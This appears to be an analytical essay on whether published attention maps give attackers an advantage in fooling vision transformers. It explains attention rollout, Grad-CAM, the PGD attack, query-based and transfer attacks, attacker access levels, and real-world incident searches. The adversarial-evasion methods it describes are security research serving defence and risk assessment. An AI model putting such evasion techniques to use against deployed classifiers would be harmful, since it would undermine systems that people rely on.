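# Do published attention maps help attackers fool vision transformers?

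## How attention maps and adversarial attacks work

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes images, usually to sort them into classes such as "beagle" or "school bus". It cuts a picture into small squares and represents each square as a list of numbers. It then mixes these lists, and a mechanism called self-attention sets how much each one contributes. Interpretability tools, the software people use to study the inside of such models, often draw these contributions as a heat map on top of the picture. This attention map is usually meant to give a user some idea of which parts of the picture mattered. As with other neural networks, someone can make a ViT misclassify an image by altering its pixels in a carefully chosen way, even when a person comparing the two versions would notice no difference.

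These facts suggest that a map of the regions that matter might also show an attacker where to aim. The question is how much an attacker gains from seeing an attention map, compared with what the same attacker could do without it. People were fooling image classifiers years before ViTs existed, so an attacker who succeeds with a map might well have succeeded without one.

### From a photograph to attention weights

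A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design that cuts the photograph into non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values.

A trained linear function turns the 768 values of each patch into a token, the vector that represents the patch inside the model. (A token also has 768 entries in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models in that paper, but 1,024 in ViT-Large.) The model adds a position vector to every token because it would otherwise have no information about where in the picture a patch came from. It also puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence, so our photograph becomes 197 tokens. The class token corresponds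 to no patch. It starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and its final state is the classifier's only input.

ViT-Base has 12 layers. Each layer has a self-attention step, where tokens exchange information, and a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. This is called a residual connection, and it will matter later, when we combine layers.

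For self-attention, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. (These queries have nothing to do with the queries that an attacker sends to a model, which come later.) Stack the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix $Q$ and the keys as the rows of $K$. The attention weights are then

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

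where $d$ is the length of a query or key, 64 in ViT-Base. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer for translating text. Row $i$ of $A$ holds the weights with which token $i$ takes in information from every token, itself included. Softmax makes the entries of each row positive and makes them add up to one.

Suppose $d = 4$ and there are three tokens: a class token, a patch with a dog's face and a patch of grass. The class token's query is (1, 2, 0, 1). The keys are (1, 0, 1, 1) for the class token, (2, 1, 0, 2) for the face and (0, 0, 3, 0) for the grass. Multiplying the query with each key entry by entry and adding up the products gives scores of 2, 6 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 1, 3 and 0. Softmax raises $e$ to each of these, which gives 2.72, 20.09 and 1, and divides by their sum, 23.80. The resulting weights are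 0.114 for the class token, 0.844 for the face and 0.042 for the grass. The layer then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and passes on the sum.

Without the division by the square root, the weights would have been 0.018, 0.980 and 0.002. Vectors with many entries tend to produce large scores, which push softmax towards giving all the weight to a single token. The gradients of softmax then almost vanish and training stalls. *Attention Is All You Need* gives this as the reason for the division.

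A real layer runs this computation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices for our photograph. Each matrix has 197 rows and 197 columns, which makes about 5.6 million attention weights in total.

### From the weights to a picture

The displayed attention map has only 196 numbers, one per patch. There is no single agreed way to reduce the model's 5.6 million attention weights to those 196 numbers, so whoever makes the map has to choose a method.

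The simplest choice is raw attention, which takes the class token's row from the last layer, averages it over the heads, and drops the weight that the class token gives to itself. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, instead showed each last-layer head separately, for a ViT they had trained without labels. Averaging can hide differences between heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in the early layers, some heads spread their weight over most of the image while others keep it on nearby patches. The map also depends on which layer is used and how the result is processed. *Teaching Matters* (2022), a comparison of ViTs trained in different ways, turns maps into outlines by keeping the patches that together hold 60% of the attention. Last-layer maps from models like Caron's often pick out the main object but are noisy,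 according to *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026).

Raw attention has an obvious gap. By the last layer a token no longer stands for its own patch alone, because it has been taking in information from other patches all the way up. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to trace the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix $I$, to account for the residual connection:

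$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Then it multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. Each entry of the resulting matrix adds up the weights of all the routes information could have taken from an input patch to a token in the final layer, where a route's weight is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose the three-token example is the upper layer of a two-layer model. The class token's row, (0.114, 0.844, 0.042), becomes (0.557, 0.422, 0.021) after mixing with the identity. Suppose also that the lower layer's rows, after the same mixing, are (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) for the class token, (0.05, 0.75, 0.20) for the face and (0.05, 0.10, 0.85) for the grass. Rollout then gives the class token a row of (0.356, 0.430, 0.214). For the same model and image, the face outweighs the grass by 20 to 1 in raw attention but by only 2 to 1 in rollout, because the face and class tokens had both already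 taken in information from the grass token in the lower layer.

Rollout is still in use. Dosovitskiy's team made the attention maps in the original ViT paper with it, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies the same recipe to models that look for defects in factory products. It is an approximation, though. It treats information as mixing linearly and leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and Abnar and Zuidema themselves urge caution for reasons of this kind. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as a description of what attention passes along, distinct from how the model's internal states actually change. (Whether attention weights measure influence on the output at all is a dispute of its own.)

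Finally, the software arranges the 196 numbers in the 14 by 14 grid for display and enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel from its nearest neighbours in the grid. This enlargement produces the smooth blobs on the screen, which add no information. Many tools also stretch the colours so that the lowest value becomes black and the highest white. This hides the actual range of the weights, so a map with weights between 0.001 and 0.2 can look just like one with weights between 0.004 and 0.006.

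### Grad-CAM and pixel gradients

Two other kinds of explanation turn up throughout the research on attacks, and they differ from attention maps in what they give away.

Grad-CAM is older than the ViT. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, the type of image model that dominated before transformers. Such a network computes a stack of feature maps, coarse grids in which each map responds to some visual pattern. To explain a class $c$, Grad-CAM computes how the score $y^c$ of that class would change with each cell of each feature map $F^k$. It averages those derivatives over the $Z$ cells of a map to get one importance weight per map, adds up the maps with these weights, and sets everything negative to zero:

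$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\right)$$

The result is again a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for some of the networks in that paper, and software again enlarges it. The method needs adjusting for ViTs because the classifier uses only the class token from the final output, so the derivatives for all the other output tokens are zero. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) instead uses the class token's attention in the last layer as the feature map.

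A Grad-CAM map depends on the chosen class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map and the "dog" map differ. Raw attention and rollout produce the same map for every class, as Chefer and colleagues point out, because neither calculation involves a class score. This difference could matter to an attacker who wants a model to classify a cat as a dog. More importantly, though, both Grad-CAM and attention maps show regions. Grad-CAM uses gradients, but it averages them and removes the negative part of the result, so the finished map doesn't show how to change any single pixel.

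A pixel-gradient tool computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each of the 150,528 input values. The derivative's size shows how strongly the score responds to that value, and its sign shows whether the score rises or falls when the value goes up. An attention map has only one number for every 768 input values, and no signs. Some gradient displays also leave out the signs and show only sizes. We will refer to attention maps and Grad-CAM as "region maps", and to any explanation that reveals the derivatives as a "gradient-valued explanation".

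### What an attack with gradients does

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, chosen to make the model err. A perturbation budget limits the size of this change, since otherwise the attacker could swap in a different photograph. In most studies, the budget is a number $\epsilon$, and the attacker may change every pixel value in the image by up to that amount. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 255, $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows each value to move by at most 8 levels, which keeps the change faint.

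An adversarial patch works the other way round. The attacker may do anything at all inside a small area and nothing outside it. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, write the altered image as

$$x' = (1 - M)\odot x + M\odot p$$

where $M$ is a mask that equals one inside the area and zero elsewhere, $p$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They give 5% of the image as a typical limit. On our photograph that is a square of about 50 by 50 pixels, the area of ten ViT patches. (The shared word is unfortunate. "Adversarial patch" always means the attacker's pattern here, and "patch" alone means one of the model's 196 squares.) Attackers usually optimise such a pattern over many images, positions and angles, so that it still works as a printed sticker in front of a camera.

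To find a perturbation, an attacker with full access to the model can use the same calculus that trained it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way of doing so in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as arguably the most widely used attack of its type. One step looks like this:

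$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ for the true class $y$, keeps only its sign for each pixel value, and moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has left the budget back within it, and the attacker repeats the process with a new gradient. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step. PGD often begins from a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker runs it several times because a single run may get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is still low.

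Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, used a common setting, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. A pixel value that starts at 100 reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient keeps the same sign. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108, where it stays unless the sign flips.

PGD works very well against ViTs without a defence. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) used it to attack three ViTs on the ImageNet photo collection, with a budget of 0.062, or about 16 levels out of 255. All three models got every attacked image wrong.

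This procedure doesn't use an attention map. The gradient passes back through every attention layer to the pixels, so it already accounts for the attention weights, even if the attacker never inspects them. An attacker can still add attention to the attack, for example by confining the perturbation to highlighted patches, rewarding changes that shift the weights, or using the map to decide where to place an adversarial patch. Only an experiment can determine whether any of these additions improves the attack.

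### What an attacker without gradients does

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker has little or none, but may be able to send inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box covers the range in between, though researchers use the term for quite different things. White-box attackers can compute any attention map themselves, so they learn nothing new from a published one. A published map could help only attackers without the model's parameters, who have two main ways to proceed.

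One option is to send queries (inputs) to the target model and learn from its answers. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by raising one pixel value slightly, sending the image again, and measuring how far the score moves. Repeating this for every pixel value in our photograph takes more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods change many pixels at once in random directions and combine the results. If the model returns only a label, the attacker has less information. The Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack in NIST's account, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original by random steps, discarding any step that brings the correct label back.

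NIST names the number of queries as the primary challenge for attacks of this kind, and an attention map could help reduce it. Ten highlighted patches contain 7,680 values, compared with 150,528 in the full image. If changes to those values matter most, the attacker has a much smaller search, but that is a big assumption.

The other way is a transfer attack. The attacker trains or obtains a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and submits the resulting image to the target. This can work because different models often make mistakes on the same altered images. The attacker may not need to query the target before submitting the image, though some attackers do so to train a surrogate that imitates it.

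### How to tell whether the map helped

Studies report an attack's outcome as either attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, or robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A stronger attack has a higher success rate and leaves the model with lower robust accuracy.

Two papers can report very different numbers for the same attack because they calculate them differently. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack on those 800 makes it misclassify 600. The attack's success rate is 75%. The model's robust accuracy is 25% of the 800, which is how Mahmood and colleagues calculate it, or 20% of all 1,000. If the attacker wanted one particular wrong class and got it in only 200 of the 600 errors, the success rate falls to 25%, but robust accuracy stays the same.

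An attack's success rate alone, even a well-defined one, doesn't show whether an attention map helped. If an attack succeeds on 75% of images with a map and 73% without it, the map adds two percentage points. The other 73 come from the optimiser, the budget and the weakness of the model. Only the two points bear on the marginal risk of publishing the map, which is the added harm beyond what attackers can already do without it. A fair comparison uses the same images, budget, number of steps or queries and, in a transfer attack, the same surrogate for both versions. A map could also help by reducing the number of queries needed for the same success rate.

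A fake map, such as a plain blob in the centre of the image, is also a useful comparison. An attack might improve simply because it concentrates its changes to the image in one area, and photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame. If the blob works as well as the real attention map, the attacker did not need the real map.

The comparison is also uninformative if PGD alone already brings robust accuracy to zero, because extra information cannot reduce it further. To detect any difference, the test has to use a smaller perturbation budget, a better defended model or an attacker with less access.

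## What gray-box attackers are assumed to have, and what real tools show

To measure how much an attention map helps an attacker, we need to know what else the attacker has. Papers on attention-guided attacks often call their attacker "gray-box", a term that covers a wide range of access. Some gray-box attackers have a large part of the model, while some attackers called "black-box" receive a detailed explanation with every answer.

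*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacks OpenVLA, a publicly available model that steers a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. OpenVLA's vision encoder, the part that turns an image into tokens, consists of two ViTs. A projection layer converts their output into input for a language model, and a final component turns the language model's output into movements. The gray-box attacker has all the parameters of the encoder and the projection layer and can read their internal features, gradients and attention maps, but has no access to the language model or the movement component.

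In *PA-Attack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption about models that answer questions about images. Their attacker has the vision encoder's parameters and gradients but not the language model's. This is plausible because most such models, according to Mei and colleagues, combine a shared vision encoder such as CLIP with different language models. If a company builds on a public encoder, attackers have access to that part of its system even if the rest is private.

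As with a white-box attacker, a published attention map wouldn't help either of them, because they can get every attention matrix by running the image through the encoder once. PA-Attack uses attention from a middle layer and recomputes the weights for the altered image partway through the attack, so a heat map of the original photograph, from whichever layer a tool's developer chose, couldn't replace those weights.

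Research on explanation interfaces assumes a much weaker attacker. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, studied a model that returns an explanation with each answer. The attacker can send images and see the answers and explanations, but doesn't have the model's parameters and can't compute gradients. Quan and colleagues report needing a tenth of the queries when the explanation reveals gradients. *XSub* (2024) also assumes access only to the target's outputs and their explanations. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) makes the same assumption, although its attacker wants to change the explanation without changing the predicted class. All three papers describe the setting as black-box.

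### A ladder of access

The table sorts attackers by what they have, roughly from least to most. The third column is about a displayed attention map of the image the attacker wants to alter.

| What the attacker has | What this amounts to | What a displayed attention map would add | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | The predicted class of each image sent | Possibly, regions to try first | The Boundary Attack |
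| Label and scores | The class, and the model's confidence in one or more classes | Possibly, regions to try first | Gradient estimation by queries |
| Scores and a region map | The same, plus a coarse map of the image | Nothing, if the region map is that attention map | Quan and colleagues, with Grad-CAM |
| Scores and a gradient-valued explanation | The same, plus a derivative for each pixel value | Probably little | Quan and colleagues, with gradients; Pesce and colleagues, with saliency maps |
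| Encoder weights and gradients | Part of the model, to run and differentiate at will | Nothing | Zhang and colleagues; Mei and colleagues |
| The whole model | Everything | Nothing | PGD on a ViT with known parameters |

*XSub* belongs with either the region maps or the gradient-valued explanations, depending on what the target returns.

So a displayed map matters mainly to attackers who would otherwise have only labels or scores. Quan and colleagues come close to testing that case, because their six explanation methods include Grad-CAM, but none of the six is an attention map.

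Real cases don't always fit the rows. Quan and colleagues also consider a model that returns a label and an explanation but no scores. Gradient displays that leave out the signs fall between a region map and a full gradient. "Scores" can mean the top score, the top few, all of them, or the raw numbers before softmax. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences and found that most simply describe the output as "a probability".

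An attacker with a gradient-valued explanation has an advantage over one with the encoder, because the explanation covers the whole model, from the pixels to the class score. The ADVLA attacker can compute gradients only as far as the projection layer. The attacker can use these to push an image's features away from the originals, expecting the robot to then fail at its task, but can't use them to calculate which change to the image would make the arm swing left.

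It also matters whether the attacker has the target's exact encoder. If a company has retrained a public encoder on its own data, the public version is only a surrogate, and an attack built on it becomes a transfer attack. In the ADVLA experiments, "gray-box" describes only which parts of the model the attack uses. A real attacker could download the language model too, because all four OpenVLA models that Zhang and colleagues attacked are public.

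Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers use all the "box" terms inconsistently. In one paper they quote, a gray-box attacker knows almost everything about the model except its training data. Another paper calls nearly the same attacker "white-box". One definition of black-box rules out any surrogate data, while another lets the attacker have models already trained for the same task. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the terms and stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each component of the entire system, including the steps before the model, is perfect, limited or zero. An attacker who has every weight may still not know how the software crops and rescales an image before the model receives it.

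### How an explanation reaches an attacker

The ladder lists what an attacker has but not where it came from. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, look at this more closely in a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model, find out whether its training data included a particular record, or reconstruct private data. They leave out adversarial examples, so applying their scheme to those takes some extra reasoning.

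They distinguish what an attacker knows about the model from what the deployed system returns. A company can keep every parameter secret and still return something almost as useful to an attacker. Take a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The derivative of the score with respect to each value is that value's weight, so one gradient-valued explanation reveals all the weights. The attacker can then calculate the constant from the score that comes with it. For a photograph with 150,528 values, an attacker with scores alone would need 150,529 queries to work out the same model.

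Neural networks are harder to copy, but gradients still help a great deal. The review describes a study by Milli and colleagues in which attackers copied a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when the queries returned labels. An attacker who wants to fool the original model can use a copy like this as a surrogate.

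Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways an attacker can get an explanation. In the simplest, the attacker sends an input and the target system returns an explanation of it. This method applies unchanged to evasion. The attacker sends an image, gets a map, alters the image, and can request a new map to see whether the model's attention has moved.

Attackers can also produce an explanation themselves by computing it on a surrogate model or estimating it from the target's outputs. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) estimates maps from queries alone and uses them to guide evasion attacks on image classifiers. Oksuz and colleagues point out that turning off a system's explanations does not prevent this. When this approach works, releasing the real map adds risk only to the extent that it helps attackers more than the map they made themselves.

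Privileged access covers information that people normally see only while training or debugging a model. In an evasion attack, an engineer who has the weights is a white-box attacker. An employee who can open a dashboard of heat maps but can't access the model is much closer to an outside user who receives maps from a service.

The review uses the term "secondary disclosure" for cases where an attacker gets an explanation that the system made for someone else, through a leak or because that person shared it. This is a serious privacy risk because the explanation may reveal the other person's data. Zhao and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, used heat maps to improve their reconstructions of private images. Such an explanation is much less useful for fooling the model. A map of another person's photograph helps if the attacker also has the photograph and can alter it before the model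 processes it. Otherwise, it helps only if it reveals a pattern in the model's behavior that holds across images, such as a detector's reliance on company logos.

Finally, a company may publish a simplified copy of its model to explain the model's overall behaviour. An attacker could use that copy as a surrogate too. An attacker can't use an attention map this way because it describes a single image.

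Oksuz and colleagues also put the comparison between an attacker with and without an explanation into a formula:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

Here $M$ measures the success of the attack $A$, for example as the attack success rate. The attacker sees the outputs $o$ and the explanation $e$ (in our case, the attention map), has other knowledge $K$, and can send $Q$ queries. For the attackers in ADVLA and PA-Attack, $K$ includes the encoder, from which they can compute $e$ themselves. Both terms then describe the same attacker, so $\Delta$ is zero. Publishing the attention map doesn't help these attackers, although they may well gain something from using attention.

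Few of the privacy studies measure $\Delta$ cleanly, because they often introduce an explanation and a better attack at the same time. In the review, Liu and colleagues used heat maps to decide which pixels to disturb when testing whether an image had been part of the training data. A version of their attack that used no explanation also beat older methods by a wide margin, so the heat maps can't account for all of the improvement. Evasion experiments can have the same problem.

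### What real systems show outsiders

Whether an attacker can benefit from a real tool depends on who sees the map, which image it is for, its resolution, and whether that person can submit another image and get another map. Repeated access helps because a map of the original image becomes outdated as the attacker changes the image.

With an open model, all four answers favour the attacker, but the map is redundant because the attacker already has the model. Software that draws attention maps needs the attention matrices, so anyone who runs it on their own computer must have the model there too. Zhang and colleagues read a 16 by 16 grid of weights from one of OpenVLA's encoders and enlarged it to the size of the image. They could do this for any image, as often as they liked, without querying the target. At most, a visualisation package saves such an attacker some programming.

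Some models are open in this sense, perhaps without their developers intending it. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps, which found that 41% of those using machine learning did not protect their models at all. Anyone who extracts a model from such an app has a complete copy of it.

Closed systems vary much more. Security researchers have described several in enough detail to show what an outsider gets:

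| System | What an outsider gets | Can they keep trying? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, in a study that Oksuz and colleagues review | A prediction and an importance value for each feature of a data record | Yes, and the attackers used repeated queries to learn how explanations relate to inputs |
| Google's Vision API, in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* | Labels for an image | Up to 10,000 queries in the test |
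| Seven phishing detectors in a 2021 competition, from Apruzzese and colleagues | The probability that a web page is a phishing page | Yes, without limit |
| A commercial phishing detector, also from Apruzzese and colleagues | At best, the news that a page has ended up on a blocklist | Only slowly, and only with a subscription |
| Facebook's spam defences, also from Apruzzese and colleagues | Perhaps a block, with no indication of which defence caused it | The first layer of defence stops rapid automated attempts |

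As the studies describe them, none of these systems shows outsiders an attention map. The Google, Microsoft and IBM services come closest, but the study used them on tabular data, not images. The sample is small and the researchers picked the systems for other reasons, so we can't infer from it how common heat maps are in products.

It does show how much attackers' access varies, even without an attention map. Query-based attacks may also work less well in practice than in the laboratory. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but its own tests on cloud services found the attacks less effective. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks' effectiveness.

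In medicine, the person who sees the map usually has no motive to attack. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, describe an attacker who alters one patient's CT scan so that the highlighted region moves while the diagnosis stays the same. A radiologist who relies on the highlight may then take a biopsy from the wrong place. The attacker needs a way to alter the scan and, in most published attacks on explanations, the model's parameters. An attacker who has those parameters doesn't need to see the hospital's display.

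Pachl and colleagues distinguish attacks like this from those that use an explanation to change a prediction. The distinction matters because a successful attack on a heat map shows that the heat map is unreliable, but not that seeing it helped an attacker.

A vision-language service that answers only in text gives users no scores or attention map. Researchers have fooled such commercial services anyway. Mei and colleagues cite a black-box attack on Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini.

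### Incident records and practitioner surveys

If explanations gave attackers a large advantage, we might expect to find real attackers using them. Several teams have searched for real attacks on AI systems, and none reports a case that involved an explanation.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a cybersecurity company about its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to examine screenshots of web pages, including one that identifies logos. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 screenshots as uncertain, all from campaigns that imitated 40 popular targets. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

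The attackers used simple methods. They changed the style of the company name in 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo in 23 and used cropping in 20. Thirteen pages had no logo. A heat map from the detector would presumably have highlighted the logo and the company name, but these attackers evidently worked out what to change without one.

The 2021 phishing competition suggests that queries may not be the main cost either. Four teams got all ten of their pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, with the fewest, were two people who made their last submission on day 42. The team in third place was one person, who finished on day 12. An attacker who wants quick results may prefer to spend an extra 288 queries, in which case a map that saves queries would be worth little. (It could be worth more if it also saved the attacker time.)

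*What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (Tuovinen and Halunen, November 2023) reports a wider search. It covered six databases, four about AI and two about cybersecurity in general, and looked for real events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused harm. Six incidents met all the criteria, 27 met them in part, and eight lacked enough detail to judge. None came from the two cybersecurity databases. In one of the six that met all the criteria, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hateful messages. In another, people made small changes to posts so that Facebook's filters would miss COVID-19 disinformation. A third was a $77 million invoice fraud that began when someone tricked a Chinese tax office's facial recognition. None of the six summaries mentions a model explanation.

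MITRE ATLAS, which lists real-world attacks, is another common source of examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) drew most of its case studies from it. One problem it identifies is that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, sometimes against real products. A catalogue entry may therefore show that an attack is possible without showing that any criminal has used it.

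Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five surveys of practitioners from 2020 to 2022, which suggest something similar. In the earliest, most participants from 28 companies did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning, and they worried mainly about tampering with training data. In the latest, the general response to questions about defences was "Why do so?" None of the quoted findings concerns explanations. These surveys measure what companies worry about, and people who have never thought about an attack are unlikely to notice one.

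*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intruders, repeats a claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It doesn't independently confirm that claim.

Tuovinen and Halunen offer four explanations for finding so few incidents: such attacks may be rare, victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation, reports may exist outside the databases, or the search may have missed some that were in them. They suspect that each plays some part.

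Attacks that use a map would be especially hard to find. Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that some of their 100 phishing pages came from gradient computations, because the finished page doesn't reveal how its author made it. When they presented the work in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." A map leaves even less of a trace, because the attacker may have looked at it once on a screen, and the server would log an ordinary request. Tuovinen and Halunen's example search terms, such as "attack" and "exploit", would find the incident only if someone had already recognised it as an attack.

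An attack leaves a usable report only if someone notices it, works out that a map played a role, makes this public, and describes it in words that a search will find. If each step happened half the time, to pick an illustrative figure, one attack in 16 would leave a usable report, and 20 separate attacks would leave none about 28% of the time. Realistic odds for the second step would be lower, making the absence of reports even less informative. The absence is still evidence against attackers using explanations routinely and on a large scale, since hundreds of such attacks would probably have produced at least a few reports.

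## What an attention map can and cannot tell an attacker

To fool an image classifier with a faint change, an attacker has to choose where to change the image and whether to raise or lower each pixel value there. An attention map can help the attacker choose where, but it gives almost no information about whether to raise or lower the values, which is much harder to guess.

### Location and direction

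Suppose the software stores each of the 196 numbers in our photograph's attention map in 8 bits, as ordinary image files do for each colour value. The map then holds at most 196 × 8 = 1,568 bits. PGD moves each pixel value according to the sign of the gradient. Those signs take one bit per value, or 150,528 bits for the same image. (If neighbouring signs tend to agree, a compressed list would be shorter.)

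An attention map gives each patch a single number, which doesn't show whether making the patch brighter, darker or greener would lower the model's confidence. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) note in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* that every method based on attention maps works at the level of patches because the map has only one number for each. They also changed the class a model assigned to an image with edits people could hardly see, but they used gradients to do it.

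A rough calculation shows how much the missing signs matter. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to all 768 values in a patch, and the attacker changes each by the same small amount. The 768 effects add up if every sign is right, but mostly cancel if the attacker picks the signs at random. The typical total is then about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28, times a single effect, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. An attacker who knows which patch matters but guesses the signs therefore typically gets less than 4% of the possible effect.

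Knowing only where to change an image helps an attacker more when the changes can be large. Someone who paints a grey square over a dog's face, or blurs a company logo as some of the phishers did, doesn't need to know which direction to change each pixel. An adversarial patch falls in between, because the map might suggest where to put it but the attacker still has to find a pattern that works. For a faint change, the attacker has to get those directions from a surrogate model or from queries.

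### How many queries a map could save

For an attacker who uses queries, we can estimate the saving. The calculation below is our own and doesn't come from a published study. (Quan and colleagues treat a related trade-off as one between bias and variance.)

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the $n$ = 150,528 pixel values. The attacker can't see $g$ but does receive exact confidence scores. Moving the image slightly in some direction $u$ of length one and querying the model again shows how fast the loss changes in that direction, which is $u \cdot g$. After probing $B$ directions at right angles to one another, the attacker can estimate the gradient as

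$$\hat{g} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} (u_i \cdot g)\,u_i$$

The estimate $\hat{g}$ is the part of the true gradient $g$ that lies in the directions probed. The cosine of the angle between them measures the quality of the estimate, because a small step along $\hat{g}$ raises the loss by that fraction of what an equally long step along $g$ would.

If the attacker draws the directions at random from the whole image, each one captures an average of $1/n$ of the gradient's squared length. The expected squared cosine is therefore $B/n$. Now suppose the attacker changes only $k$ of the pixel values, and these hold a share $r$ of the gradient's squared length. Each direction then captures an average of $r/k$, so the expected squared cosine is $rB/k$, as long as $B$ is no larger than $k$. Dividing the second result by the first gives the gain from the map:

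$$\frac{rB/k}{B/n} = \frac{rn}{k}$$

A random selection of pixels holds, on average, a share $r = k/n$ of the gradient's squared length, which makes the gain exactly one. Searching a smaller area therefore helps only if the area holds more than this share.

Suppose the attacker picks the 20 brightest of the 196 patches, so $k$ = 15,360, and those patches hold 30% of the gradient's squared length. The gain is 0.3 × 150,528 / 15,360, or about 2.9. With 1,000 probes, the squared cosine is about 0.020 with the map and 0.007 without it. An attacker without the map would need about 2,940 probes to reach 0.020.

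Confining the change to 20 patches also limits how strong the attack can become. After 15,360 probes, the attacker knows the full gradient inside those patches. If the budget limits the squared length of the change, the best change within the patches has, to first order, $\sqrt{r}$, or about 0.55, times the effect of the best change to the whole image. The table shows both quantities for other values of $r$.

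| Share of the gradient's squared length in the 20 patches ($r$) | Gain in queries | Greatest effect, compared with changing the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 (the average for random patches) | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 4.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 7.8 | 0.89 |

The loss of strength is worse under the more common budget, which lets each pixel value change by up to $\epsilon$, because leaving one pixel alone doesn't allow a larger change elsewhere. If $r$ is 0.3 and the gradient is spread evenly within the 20 patches and evenly over the rest, the best change confined to those patches has about 18% of the effect of the best change to the whole image. An attacker could avoid this loss by starting in the bright patches and moving on to the others later, which keeps some of the early saving.

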